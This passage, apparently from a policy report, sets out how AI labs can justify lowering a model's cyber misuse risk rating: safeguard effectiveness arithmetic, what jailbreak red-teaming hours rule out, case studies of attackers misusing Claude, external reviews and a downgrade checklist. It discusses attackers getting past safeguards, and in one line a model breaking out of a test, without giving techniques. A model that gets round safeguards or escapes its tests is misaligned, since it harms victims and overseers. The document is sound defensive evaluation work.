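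The lab should use the low end of its effectiveness estimate in the formula. Suppose tests put effectiveness at 96%, with a range from 92% to 98%, and coverage is 95%. The overall cut is 91% using the central estimate, which is enough to justify a lower rating, but only 87% using the low end, which is too small.

A downgrade of one tier can also reflect very different reductions in risk. If a tier covers everything from $100 million to $1 billion, a model rated at $110 million drops to the tier below after a 10% cut, while a model rated at $900 million needs an 89% cut.

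### What a test with no findings rules out

Labs often report that testers worked for many hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If findings come independently and at a steady average rate, then:

chance of no findings = e^(−expected number of findings)

If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, which is about the length of the public bounty Anthropic ran on Opus 4.8, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above three findings per 1,000 hours. At exactly that rate, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%.

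Real attackers can work far longer than the testers did. A hundred people working 100 hours each make 10,000 attacker hours, and at the highest rate consistent with the test results, they would find about 30 universal jailbreaks. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But at a rate of 0.7 per 1,000 hours, the testers would have had about an even chance of finding nothing, and the attackers would still expect to find seven.

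A lab that relies only on counting hours would need about 584,000 hours of testing without a finding to show that 10,000 attacker hours have less than a 5% chance of producing one. That is 280 people working full time for a year.

A lab can get more evidence from each hour of testing by making the testers stronger than the attackers it expects. It can hire better people, tell them how the safeguards work and show them which layer stopped each attempt. If they still fail after 1,000 hours, that may be as much evidence as many more hours of failed attempts by ordinary attackers. Ten experts working for 100 hours each are also a better test than 1,000 people trying for an hour each, because people mostly can't learn from their failures in an hour.

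A lab could also raise its reward for a jailbreak until somebody submits one. If nobody does at $50,000 but somebody does at $500,000, the lab has a rough price to compare with the attacker budget in its rating.

### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence for a downgrade to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | What the lab has promised to do | The lab may not keep the promise, or it may not work |
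| Block rates | How often the safeguards stop a known set of requests | Attackers write new ones, and the few that get through may do most of the harm |
| Funded adaptive tests | How much time, skill and money it takes to get past the safeguards | Testers may be less patient than attackers |
| Coverage audits | Which safeguards run on which routes | The auditor may not know about every route |
| Misuse found after release | What real attackers managed to do | Nobody knows how much misuse remains hidden |
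| Measured harm | How much damage the safeguards prevented | It comes late and needs a fair comparison |

Policy documents come last because there is little evidence that they work. Drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the real-world effectiveness of labs' frameworks as "largely untested" and finds it unclear whether the commitments would hold under pressure.

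Coverage audits rank above adaptive tests because audit results need less interpretation. An auditor can send a harmful test request down each route and see whether the classifier blocks it. A large enough gap in coverage rules out a lower rating, as the 85% example shows. Adaptive tests are still necessary because a classifier can run on every route and block few harmful requests.

No one can measure the harm a model causes before its release. A reviewer could reasonably accept a downgrade of one tier after strong adaptive tests and a coverage audit, if the rating expires within a few months. A downgrade of two tiers would require the safeguards to prevent 99% of the harm, and it is hard to see how tests before release could establish that for hacking.

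Researchers have found no randomised trials of companies' security controls, but AI labs could run one on their own safeguards after releasing a model. A lab could apply stricter identity checks to a random half of new accounts, monitor both halves equally and compare how much misuse it finds. No user would have weaker safeguards than they do now. The trial would measure misuse rather than damage, but it would show whether the checks caused any difference between the two halves.

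### What misuse found after release can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in, but those 54 had some of the highest risk scores. The data show which stages of an attack people used Claude for before Anthropic stopped them, and can help a lab decide what safeguards to improve.

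It is less clear whether misuse is getting worse. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a big change, but it is hard to rule out because of how the sample was chosen. From a larger number of bans, Anthropic selected the accounts it knew enough about to classify their methods, and that knowledge could also have improved during the year.

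The scores combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They don't measure harm, and Guru and colleagues say they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

A lab could estimate the misuse it misses with the method Microsoft used for hacked accounts. It would review a random sample of accounts much more thoroughly than usual. If the review found ten malicious accounts, four of which normal monitoring had caught, and the lab had banned 2,000 accounts that year, the estimated total would be about 5,000 malicious accounts. With only ten cases, the 95% range would run from about 2,700 to 16,000, so the sample would have to be large enough to find many more.

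Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds evidence about victims. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Serious harm therefore happened despite the safeguards on the Claude models involved, but these cases can't show how common such harm is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical.

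For about three weeks, one attacker in the report used an AI access key stolen from a victim. A rating that assumed every account costs an attacker $5,000 in identity checks would have been wrong about this attacker.

All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of that period. Attackers may not have switched to it yet, or Anthropic may not have noticed those who did. If some attackers used Opus because Fable blocked them, Fable's safeguards worked but did not stop the victims from losing their data.

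Evidence about observed misuse can raise a rating more readily than it can lower one. A single confirmed attack may disprove a claim that such attacks are out of reach. A year without detected attacks is weak evidence of low risk unless the lab can estimate how much misuse it would have noticed.

### Who checks the rating and who pays if it is wrong

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show why someone outside the lab should check the argument as well as the conclusion. Anthropic based its "very low" rating for automated research partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few participants and its questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, and its argument didn't cover the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating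 all of it.

METR found the report's support for the rating inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. A lab that reaches the right rating by a weak argument gives readers little reason to trust the next rating it reaches the same way.

In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) also agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. On their own, those weeks are little evidence about rare disasters, since six weeks without an incident would rule out only rates above about 26 incidents a year.

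Neither review covered a cyber misuse rating, and the audits now planned may not either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that six companies had agreed with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

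The audits may also be too narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This describes a model that breaks out of a test, but it may not cover one that helps a criminal attack a bank at the criminal's request. An auditor could therefore approve these controls without looking at the evidence behind a misuse rating. The labs also choose their own auditors, so it matters whether the auditors can publish their findings without the lab's approval.

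Insurers need less supervision of this kind because they pay for their own mistakes. Suppose a lab estimates that its model will cause $5 million of damage a year, and the true figure is $50 million. An insurer that priced cover for this damage at the lab's figure would lose $45 million a year. The lab might lose nothing, so it has more reason than the insurer to produce the artificially low estimates that Koessler and colleagues warn about.

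A lab can stake its own money on its risk estimate. Suppose it says there is a 1% chance that anyone will find a universal jailbreak within three months, and offers $5 million to the first person who does. Its expected payout is $50,000 if the estimate is right, but $2.5 million if the true chance is 50%. These sums are small for a large lab, but the prize would attract skilled testers, and overconfidence would cost the lab money.

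### A checklist for a downgrade

If the answer to any of the first nine questions is no, the model should keep its inherent risk rating. The last four questions help determine how long a lower rating should last.

1. Does the lab state the harm, the attackers, the deployment and the period that the rating covers, and put a number on the remaining risk?
2. Did the lab measure the model's ability with safeguards off, and with the tools and time that a serious attacker would have?
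3. Has someone outside the lab checked which safeguards run on each route, including those for staff, contractors, testers and trusted users?
4. Using the low end of each estimate, do coverage and effectiveness multiply to at least 90% for one tier, or 99% for two?
5. Is the cut still large enough after allowing for attackers who switch routes, jailbreaks that defeat every layer, and stolen weights?
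6. Did skilled testers with a strong financial reason to succeed attack the finished product with all its safeguards on, and did the lab publish their hours, budget and results?
7. Did the tests include tasks that weaker models can't do, so that they would reveal how much of the model's ability a jailbreak unlocks?
8. Was the testers' effort large enough to support the attacker budget in the rating?
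9. Has an independent reviewer seen the full evidence and said publicly that it supports the rating?
10. Does the rating have an expiry date, after which the model returns to its inherent risk rating until new tests justify another downgrade?
11. Has the lab named the events that would cancel the rating early, and can it fix or shut off a jailbreak faster than an attacker can use it?
12. Does the lab search random samples of accounts for misuse and publish an estimate of how much it misses?
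13. Does the lab lose a meaningful amount of money if the rating turns out to be too low?
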